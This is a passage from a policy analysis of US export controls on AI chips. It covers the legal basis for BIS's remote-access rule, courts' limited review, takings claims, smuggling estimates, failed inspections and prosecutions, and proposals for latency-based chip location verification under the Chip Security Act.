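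BIS can respond by citing the same statute. The U.S. Code defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country". A GPU in Malaysia is an item, so BIS can argue that its owner changes the chip's end use by switching from local customers to one in Shenzhen.

The 2009 opinion also gives BIS some support for control after the sale. Exporters could then ship certain computers without a licence if nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, had no access to them, in person or over a network. BIS advised that this condition still applied when the new owner used the computer to provide a service that the EAR did not cover, but it exempted clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. An operator that rents out 800 H100s for a year usually knows which 800 they are, so the reason for that exemption largely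 no longer applies.

Operators have two further arguments from the wording. A company that bought GPUs to rent to anyone could say that its end use has always been renting, so a new customer does not change it, and that a customer in Shenzhen is not "within the same foreign country" as a chip in Malaysia. BIS would probably reply that end use includes what work the chips do and for whom, and that the phrase about the country describes where the item is. BIS's reading seems more natural on both points, but both are open to dispute.

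BIS's authority also varies across the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) distinguishes the new controls on shipping chips from the restrictions on using them abroad. BIS's authority is clearest over shipping, because a seller that sends GPUs to Malaysia, knowing that the data centre will exceed the threshold, is plainly exporting or reexporting an item. A later change of customers could plausibly count as an in-country transfer.

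The deadline of 17 February 2027 for existing services is the hardest part to defend. An operator that was already renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company and continues to do so has changed neither the use nor the user, so it is hard to see which export, reexport or transfer its licence would authorise. But BIS threatens only to refuse future exports, which it can do anyway, so it may be able to enforce the deadline without proving that the continued service was illegal.

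### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a simpler solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the exports, reexports and in-country transfers that ECRA allows the government to control. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another, by 369 votes to 22, in January 2026, but the Senate has passed neither. The bill was not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach to the annual defence bill. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

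WilmerHale notes that Congress described the bill as an expansion of authority under ECRA. Operators will ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had that power. The point is fair but may not persuade a court, because judges usually infer little from bills that Congress has not enacted. A legislator may vote against a bill for many reasons, and an agency may ask for clearer wording simply to avoid lawsuits.

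Courts give more weight to an agency's past position when it has denied for years that it had a power. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes, partly because the agency had long told Congress that it could not, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws on that assumption. Congress has passed no comparable law on renting AI chips, so the case helps operators less than it first appears to.

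If the bill became law, BIS would no longer have to describe renting a chip as a change in its use. BIS could probably also control access to data centres in Virginia, which the November rule does not cover. The new law would not settle whether rentals before 2026 were legal, and defendants would cite it as evidence that the old law did not cover rentals.

### Can BIS apply its 2026 reading to 2024 sales?

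BIS now reads its 2023 rule as covering chips "for" a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A court could accept that reading and still stop BIS from punishing earlier sales. American law requires fair notice, so an agency may not punish conduct that a careful reader of its rules could not have known was prohibited.

The leading case is *General Electric v. EPA*, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1995. The Environmental Protection Agency had fined General Electric for how it disposed of a toxic chemical. The court found the agency's interpretation of its regulations permissible but cancelled the fine because the company could not have identified that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's public statements.

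BIS's public statements between 2023 and 2026 would help a chip seller. In the October 2023 rule, BIS expressed concern that China might use rented computing to undermine the controls, asked for public comments and said it was still considering how to respond. If BIS had just prohibited the most concentrated kind of rental, it could have been expected to say so there. National Law Review (2026) adds that when BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited rentals to China. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The majority test can cover a site with 100 H100s, which needs only about 0.13 megawatts before cooling.

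Mondaq (2026) summarises the May 2026 guidance as requiring a licence to export chips "to" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. A company that read the guidance carefully would have checked who owned the data centre but might not have checked who rented it.

Even supporters of the November rule seem to have understood the old one this way. The Select Committee on the CCP wrote of a "loophole", but if BIS's reading is right, many of the largest rentals were already illegal. Jones Day refers to a gap that had "allowed" access, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes that the existing rules "arguably did not prevent" it. These comments came after the sales, so they cannot prove what a seller understood in 2024, but they suggest that its understanding was common.

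BIS has a stronger case against some companies than others. In its 2009 letter, BIS answered a provider that could not see what its customers were running, and warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The letter dealt with the provider's service, not the earlier sale of the hardware, and did not consider a data centre built for one Chinese company. A seller who knew in 2024 that a Chinese company had paid for the GPUs would have trouble claiming surprise, because any reading of the word "for" covers that sale. A seller whose customer bought 100 GPUs and later rented 60 of them to a Chinese firm has an excellent defence, partly because the seller did not know about the rental when it shipped the chips.

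Under ECRA, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. For a sale of 1,000 chips at $25,000 each, the maximum would be $50 million. BIS generally has five years to act, so a sale made in December 2023 could lead to a penalty until December 2028. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, and prosecutors would struggle to prove wilfulness against a company that had relied on BIS's published advice.

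A foreign operator may be less able than an American seller to use the fair-notice argument, because the argument comes mainly from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In 2020 the Supreme Court repeated that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Malaysian company could still raise the point in BIS's own proceedings, but an American server maker that BIS accuses of selling to such an operator is the company most likely to establish the principle.

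### What a court may review

People who challenge a federal regulation normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how agencies make decisions. The APA requires agencies to give notice of most new rules and consider public comments, and it lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. Congress removed most of these protections for export controls. Under section 4821 of ECRA, as printed in the U.S. Code, BIS's functions "shall not be subject to" sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of the APA.

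| APA sections | What they normally require or allow |
|---|---|
| 551 | Definitions used in the rest of the Act |
| 553 | Notice of proposed rules and a chance to comment |
| 554 to 557 | Formal hearings before an impartial official |
| 558 | Warning, and a chance to comply, before most licence revocations |
| 559 | The Act's relationship to other laws |
| 701 to 706 | Lawsuits against agencies in federal court |

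This is why BIS could put the November rule into effect before hearing any comments, and why it can claim, in *Revocation or suspension of licenses*, the power to revoke any export licence without notice. Section 558 would usually require another agency to tell the licence holder what it had done wrong and give it a chance to correct the problem.

The list of exclusions does not include section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so companies can request records, although ECRA separately keeps most licensing information confidential. The President must also notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and explain the reasons. This gives Congress a chance to object, but it does not give exporters grounds to sue.

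The exclusion from judicial review is older than ECRA. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, described the previous statute as making licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". Today an exporter can appeal a refused or revoked licence to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, the same agency that made the decision.

Section 4821 has two exceptions, one for the foreign boycott rules, which do not matter here, and one for civil penalties, which BIS can impose only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. BIS starts a penalty case with a charging letter that sets out the alleged facts and the provisions it believes the company broke. An administrative law judge hears the evidence, and the company can argue both that BIS misread the 2023 rule and that BIS did not give fair notice. The National Academies found that, under the previous statute, it was "far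 easier" to get a court to review enforcement actions than purely administrative decisions. ECRA is less clear about how closely a court may examine the final penalty, because the exception restores the hearing but not the APA's general right to sue.

Two kinds of lawsuit remain possible without the APA. A company with constitutional rights can claim that BIS violated them, since the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak very clearly to prevent such claims. A company can also argue that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely beyond the power Congress gave them. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit accepted such an argument under the old export statute, ruling against the Commerce Department because the official reviewing a penalty case had overturned the hearing judge's decision in a way the statute did not permit.

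Ultra vires claims seldom succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to "a Hail Mary pass". The claimant generally has to show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute, and ECRA does not expressly forbid BIS to control remote access. An operator could cite the act's policy section, under which BIS may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" listed there, including American economic leadership. But those objectives conflict, and a judge is unlikely to treat them as a prohibition.

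The closest precedent is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, and the company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human-rights reasons. The D.C. Circuit refused to order its removal while the case continued, because the company was unlikely to prove the extreme error that an ultra vires claim requires. By contrast, in 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from listing the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon's list does not fall under ECRA, so the judge could review the evidence under the APA, and he found it very weak.

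An operator with a reasonable argument about the meaning of "in-country transfer" would therefore have little chance of winning if it sued BIS directly. It would have a better chance if it raised the argument as a defence, but it would first have to risk a penalty or the loss of its chip supply. Few operators that need Nvidia's next generation of chips will want to take that risk.

### Revoked permits and the Fifth Amendment

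The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Exporters and importers have argued that revoking a trade permit is a taking, but courts have consistently rejected the argument. The courts reason that the owner still has the goods and has lost only a permission to trade, which the government never promised to keep in force.

Mitchell Arms, an American gun dealer, had contracted for semi-automatic rifles from Yugoslavia and had permits to import them. In 1989, after a gunman killed five children at a school in California, the federal firearms bureau suspended the permits and then revoked them. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most claims for money against the government, denied compensation. The court reasoned that Mitchell's expected profit from selling the rifles in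 the United States depended on the permits rather than on owning the rifles, and that Mitchell had chosen to enter a business it knew the government regulated closely.

The same court extended this reasoning to foreign policy in *B-West Imports v. United States* (1996). President Clinton had banned imports of Chinese weapons and ammunition in May 1994, and officials revoked existing import permits. The importers argued that a power to "control" imports allowed licensing but not a complete ban, and that the ban took their property. The court rejected both arguments. Chip exporters would get the same answer, since ECRA also tells the President to "control" trade and any licence is revocable under BIS's regulations.

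*Chang v. United States* (1988) concerned contracts rather than permits. American engineers in Libya's oil industry sought compensation for the pay they lost after President Reagan ordered Americans in early 1986 to stop performing contracts there. The Federal Circuit rejected their claim, partly because relations with Libya had been poor for years and the engineers should have known that sanctions were possible. Officials would argue that anyone who signed a chip contract with a Chinese customer after October 2022 should likewise have known that restrictions were possible.

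*Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) also weighs against compensating a buyer whose supplier cannot deliver. Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate at a low price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed Omnia nothing. The Malaysian company waiting for GPUs is in a weaker position than Omnia because BIS is not taking the chips for government use.

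### What a seller or buyer could still claim

A company's claim would be stronger if officials kept the chips. If BIS stopped a lawful shipment and the government used the GPUs in its own laboratories, the government would have taken property in the ordinary sense. But courts generally treat a seizure for an export violation as law enforcement rather than a taking.

Restricting chips that an operator already owns also differs from revoking a permit, because it limits how the operator can use its own property. American courts still rarely award compensation if the owner has other profitable uses for the property. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling artefacts made with eagle feathers, even though the owners had acquired them before the law existed. The owners could still keep, display or donate the artefacts. An operator that loses a Chinese customer can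 rent its H100s to almost anyone else. A government order to disable the chips would leave the operator with much less, and an American owner could reasonably sue.

Even then, a foreign owner probably could not claim compensation. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), a woman in Uzbekistan claimed that local authorities had destroyed her cafeteria, next to the US embassy in Tashkent, at the embassy's request. The Federal Circuit held that she could not claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, because she was a foreigner, her property was abroad and she had no substantial connection with the United States. A Malaysian owner of a data centre in Johor would face the same obstacle, but could argue that buying American chips created a connection. American investment treaties do not help such owners, since they protect foreigners' investments in the United States, not in their own countries.

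A company might instead claim that the government had broken a contract. But an export licence is not a contract, and a company that does have a contract with the government may still lose. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant bought silk from the army, and the government's railway administration then banned silk shipments by freight. The price fell before he could deliver the silk to his customer. The Supreme Court held that the government as seller was not responsible for what it did as a public authority. A Gulf company that invested in American data centres in return for chip approvals would therefore need a clause in which the US government clearly agreed to bear the risk of a change in policy.

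A claim for the return of money is more promising. ECRA bars fees for export licence applications, and a company can sue to recover money that the government collected illegally. If Nvidia paid any of the promised 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China, it might have a claim, though the government would reply that Nvidia had agreed to the arrangement. Nvidia also has good reason not to sue the department that licenses its exports.

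In practice, the contract determines which company bears the loss. Taxpayers share it only if Congress or the administration chooses to help, as the Agriculture Department did for grain exporters in 1980.

### The Sensor ruling

Foreign judges do not have to accept any of this. The most famous example is from the 1982 dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland was a Dutch company whose ultimate parent, Geosource, was in Houston. It had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect ground vibrations, to a French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, for use in the Soviet Union. After President Reagan extended his embargo to foreign subsidiaries, Sensor told the French company it was bound by the embargo. The French company asked the District Court in The Hague for an urgent order.

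On 17 September 1982, the court ruled that Dutch law governed the contract, but accepted that it might have to respect a foreign law with a close enough connection to the deal. It therefore considered three grounds on which international law might allow the United States to regulate this sale.

| Possible ground for US jurisdiction | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Sensor's nationality | Sensor was Dutch, because it was incorporated there and a 1956 treaty with the United States recognised that test |
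| Protection of the state | The principle covered a country's security, not its wider foreign policy |
| Effects in the United States | A non-American company's export of goods that did not come from America had no direct and illicit effect there |

The court ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones, with a penalty for each day of delay. The US government lifted the embargo two months later, so no higher court had to decide whether the order was correct.

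A data centre in Amsterdam that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company could cite the ruling to justify continuing, and the customer could cite it to force the operator to continue. The nationality argument for American control would be even weaker than in 1982 if the operator had no American parent. The other arguments would be stronger than in 1982. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS justifies the November rule by the danger of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance, which sound more like security concerns than general foreign policy. The geophones were not American goods, whereas an American company designs the H100 and a Taiwanese factory makes it, so a judge could decide either way whether it "comes from" the United States.

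European courts now also follow a different method. Under a 2008 EU regulation on contracts, a judge can enforce a foreign public-policy law against the parties if it is the law of the country where they must perform the contract. For a data centre in Amsterdam, that country is the Netherlands. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in the *Nikiforidis* case (2016) that judges may not apply other countries' public-policy laws directly, but may consider them as facts. The operator could therefore argue that the threat to its chip supply means it cannot reasonably perform, and the outcome would depend on Dutch contract law and the wording of the agreement.

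English and Singaporean courts also tend to focus on the contract's wording. In *Lamesa v. Cynergy* (2020), the English Court of Appeal let a British bank withhold interest from a company linked to a sanctioned Russian, because the loan agreement excused non-payment "in order to comply with any mandatory provision of law". The judges accepted that this could include American sanctions. In *Kuvera v. JPMorgan Chase* (2023), Singapore's highest court ruled against a bank that had refused to pay under a letter of credit because a ship was on its internal sanctions list. The bank had a sanctions clause but could not prove that the ship was under sanctions.

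The Singapore ruling could matter a great deal under the November rule, which encourages operators to act on suspicion. Suppose a Singaporean operator ends a contract because it thinks its customer has a hidden Chinese parent. Chip sellers will approve, but if the customer sues, the operator may have to prove the connection or pay damages. A clause that lets the operator terminate on reasonable suspicion would be much safer than one that covers only an actual breach of export law.

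Malaysian law excuses a party from a contract when an event it could not prevent makes performance unlawful. A court would probably look first at Malaysian law, so an operator could rely on this rule for the seven blacklisted companies that its own government has told it to stop serving. For other Chinese customers, it would need an export-compliance clause.

A favourable judgment would also not protect an operator from BIS. When the US government cut off Dresser's French subsidiary in 1982 for obeying the French government, an American judge denied immediate relief. An operator with enough chips might accept that risk, but one that expects to buy new GPUs every year will usually find it cheaper to pay damages to one customer than to risk being cut off.

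### Which rulings would settle the rest

US courts have largely settled that BIS can withdraw the licence for undelivered chips, that the company has almost no way to challenge the decision on its merits, and that the Fifth Amendment does not require compensation. Only Congress is likely to change this, for example by restoring some form of contract sanctity or letting exporters sue under the APA.

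The majority-renter claim could reach a federal court if BIS charged a seller over a 2024 shipment and the seller refused to settle. The court might decide what "for an entity" meant in 2023, or avoid that question by finding that the seller had no fair notice. A fair-notice ruling would protect past sellers but leave BIS free to apply its reading from November 2026 onwards. BIS could avoid the risk of a court ruling by offering lenient settlements, which most companies would probably accept.

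A ruling on whether a change of renters is an in-country transfer is harder to obtain. It could come from a penalty case against an operator that took on a large Chinese customer after 19 November without a licence. An operator could also sue in the D.C. Circuit, but under the ultra vires standard the court might decide only that BIS's reading was not absurd. That would keep the rule in force without settling what ECRA means. The Senate could answer the question for future rentals much faster by passing the Remote Access Security Act, or the next Congress could start again with a new bill.

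## Can a government tell where delivered chips are and who uses them?

BIS must find a violation before it can bring a case that would settle the law. Suppose an American firm sells 1,000 GPUs to a company in Malaysia. A year later the GPUs may be in Shenzhen, or they may still be in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen uses them remotely. Officials can check a chip's location with an inspection or a signal. To find out who is using it, they need contracts, payment records and company records, which somebody may have falsified.

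### How many chips have reached China

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Prosecutors and researchers have since produced considerable evidence of it, but nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the totals politicians quote are statistical estimates.

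CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, a median of 140,000 GPUs in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a plausible value for each unknown quantity and calculates the total. They modelled two kinds of smuggler. One sets up shell companies that buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and send them on to China. The other runs a real cloud company abroad, buys large numbers of chips from server makers and re-exports some of them. Many of the inputs came from press reports, such as one about a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

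Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, combined two estimates of chip smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The first started with the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 "H100-equivalents" (a unit that converts different chips into H100s by computing power). The researchers discounted this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the traffic, most likely about 25 per cent. This assumption matters more than any other. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 25 per cent implies 400,000 in all, while a rate of 80 per cent implies 125,000.

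The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number each probably sells, then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. Its median is about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on known cases.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
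| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power would be about a third of China's AI computing power. At the top of its range, China would have smuggled more computing power than it bought legally or made itself. The three estimates are roughly consistent, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method to estimate resale.

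Two of the known cases, one involving servers made by Super Micro and the other involving chips imported by the Singapore company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of Epoch AI's figure of 282,000. No court has ruled on how many chips went to China in either case.

Governments can partly check where chips have gone by comparing countries' trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well. Malaysian exporters have a reason to hide the shipments, and Chinese importers have much less reason to, because selling these chips is legal in China. But countries often classify and value the same goods differently, so Epoch AI says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

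C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, used individual records to identify 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips. These numbers are much smaller than the estimates, but each shipment or purchase corresponds to a document that an investigator can follow up.

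### Inspections

BIS relies heavily on end-use checks, in which an official visits the foreign company. The Commerce Department's internal watchdog distinguishes checks made before BIS decides on a licence from verifications made after shipment (Commerce OIG, 2026). BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 came before shipment. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of all the checks.

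There were only 11 of these officers abroad in 2025, according to the findings of a bill reproduced by Congress.wiki. Each would have made nearly 150 checks that year, or about three a week, across all the types of goods that BIS controls. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, complained in 2025 that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia. More money may help, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $191 million in 2025. But the congressional watchdog GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

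The Super Micro case shows how an inspection can fail even when an officer turns up. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that brokers repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To pass a Commerce Department inspection, two brokers allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025, more than six months after at least $510 million of the servers allegedly went to China.

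Smugglers had reportedly used this trick before. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist, told the House science committee about a 2024 report in The Information that they copied serial numbers onto other servers when they learned that an inspection was coming. An officer who counts boxes and reads labels will not catch this, but one who connects to the servers and queries the chips for their identity probably would, because a dummy cannot respond.

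In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had also secretly placed tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. The shipments included products from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker can help build a criminal case, but officials have to suspect the shipment first.

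### Prosecutions

The Justice and Commerce departments say they have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list in June 2025*. Singapore and Taiwan have brought their own cases.

| Case | Goods | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One of three defendants pleaded guilty in October 2026; one awaits trial; one is a fugitive |
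| Singapore fraud case | $390 million of servers | Police charged three men in February 2025 |
| Greg Lui, California | More than $300 million of servers | FBI and Commerce investigation; arrested by October 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported | A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| Taiwan | Nvidia B300s | Prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 |

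Super Micro is not a defendant, and it cut ties with the three men charged. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty and admitted conspiring to violate export controls and obstructing justice. His plea does not prove the charges against the other two, who include Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw.

These cases show that smugglers can go to prison, but the chips had left long before the arrests. Lui allegedly shipped his servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. A buyer could now apply for a licence for one of the models the defendants had smuggled.

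BIS's wider enforcement figures provide little information about chips. The agency counted 65 criminal convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, but some were of people who sent firearms and drones to Mexico.

### How a chip can show roughly where it is

An alternative to sending an inspector is to ask the chip. Modern data-centre GPUs contain a secret cryptographic key, which lets a customer confirm that the hardware is genuine. Location verification combines this key with a timer, in four steps:

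1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which only that chip could have produced. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance.
4. The landmark measures how long the exchange took and calculates how far away the chip could be.

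Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The maximum distance between the chip and the landmark, in kilometres, is therefore 200 × *t* / 2, where *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be across the border in Johor. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there through fibre would take almost 20 milliseconds. A smuggler could shorten the delay with a radio link, since signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, but a reply within 10 milliseconds would still mean the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometres away and so not in China.

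The result is only an upper limit on the distance, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment causes delays, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. This matters little in Johor, but Taipei is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out China. Landmarks close to the data centre would help.

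An owner can delay a chip's signal but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A smuggled chip can therefore seem farther from the landmark than it is, but not nearer, unless someone extracts its key and puts it in another device. GPS signals are easier to fake and rarely reach inside a data centre.

The simplest way for a smuggler to evade location verification is to disconnect the chip. Verification therefore works only if the owner has to prove at regular intervals that the chip is where it should be, and a missed check counts as a failure. Officials would then know that a chip was missing and who had bought it, but not where it had gone. They would also need a register of which chips belong where. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed this method of verification and recommended such a register.

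Chips that are not plugged in are harder to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that the method reveals little during shipping and storage. In the Super Micro case, the brokers claimed that the servers were in a warehouse, so officials would have needed to set a deadline for installing them or send an inspector to switch some on.

### What has been tested, and what it would cost

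Transformer reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. This shows that an existing GPU can sign a challenge quickly enough to be useful, but not how many honest data centres would fail the check because of slow networks. In the 2000s, researchers used a related timing method to locate ordinary internet computers whose operators were not trying to deceive them. They reported median errors of under 100 kilometres in the United States and less in western Europe.

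Nvidia has gone further in tracking its chips than it once said was sensible. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built optional software that uses communication delays to estimate a chip's location, first for its Blackwell chips. Nvidia will also require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which, according to Eastland, can locate processors for US government audits. The requirement covers the kind of company that smugglers have used as a front, but it does not clearly cover a distributor that resells servers and never runs them. Nvidia also operates the system itself, and it loses revenue if it cuts off a customer.

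IAPS thought that adding the software feature would probably cost less than $1 million. Transformer cites IAPS's estimate that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That would be a modest addition to BIS's budget, although officials would also have to investigate the alarms.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the timing method with physical inspections, video inspections, mailing chips back, inventory software, GPS and inferring location from network connections. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Only physical inspection and the timing method met all four of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated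 scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. This result depends on the researchers' assumptions about cost and detection, but the scenarios covered many different assumptions. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a follow-up, which makes sense because somebody has to visit the site when a chip stops responding.

### The Chip Security Act

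Congress may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would cover the AI chips and computers that BIS classifies as 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether someone has illegally diverted the product. A chip already abroad would apparently not need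 a mechanism if its owner and use stayed the same.

The bill does not require the timing method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives. Commerce would choose the method, and its choice would largely decide whether the law worked. Attestations would mostly be promises from companies, some of which smuggle chips. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. With a few days' warning, a smuggler can set up dummy servers for the inspectors to find.

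The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's own representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing. Nvidia now intends to impose location software on some customers itself, which makes the claim that tracking is infeasible hard to defend. The industry's better argument is that foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to Washington. The bill is meant to limit that fear. It does not require mechanisms such as a "kill switch", according to a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

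The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress still has to pass the final version, as it has done every year for half a century. If the President signs it in late December and the one-year limit stays in the bill, Commerce will have until late December 2027 to impose the requirement.

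### Whose work a chip does

Even a perfect location check would not detect remote users. If a Malaysian university uses 800 H100s in Johor on Monday and a company in Shenzhen uses them on Tuesday, the chips will return the same reply in the same time on both days. Tech Policy Press published a similar objection to tracking, that a GPU in Singapore could be running services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The Atlantic Council, which supports the Chip Security Act, accepts that location data alone cannot fully determine end use.

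To learn who uses the chips, officials need the operator's records. A contract names the customer, and bank records show who pays. Account logs show when people connect and from where, and the operator's scheduling system shows how many chips each customer has. Avellar suggests that exporters use corporate filings to look for hidden owners and compare a customer's declared use with its actual business. A furniture importer that rents 800 GPUs, for example, should have to explain why. But Avellar presents ownership screening as a check before the sale, not a way to monitor the customer afterwards. Even with the due-diligence duties in the November rule, most of this information comes from the operator and its customers.

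Companies that sell or rent out chips may prefer not to know too much about who uses them. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models there on rented Nvidia chips, and planned to take the results home. The company had earlier signed the rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. According to Tom's Hardware, when Singapore tightened its scrutiny, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register a Malaysian entity, which then became the customer on paper.

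The Journal put the rental at about 300 servers. If each held eight H100s, they provided about 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold that BIS set in November 2026. The rental may well have been lawful at the time, though it would need a licence now. Malaysia's government told Fortune (2025) and other outlets that it was checking the reports. But an official examining the operator's files would see a Malaysian company paying the bill, and the connection logs might show no one in China because the data had been carried in by suitcase.

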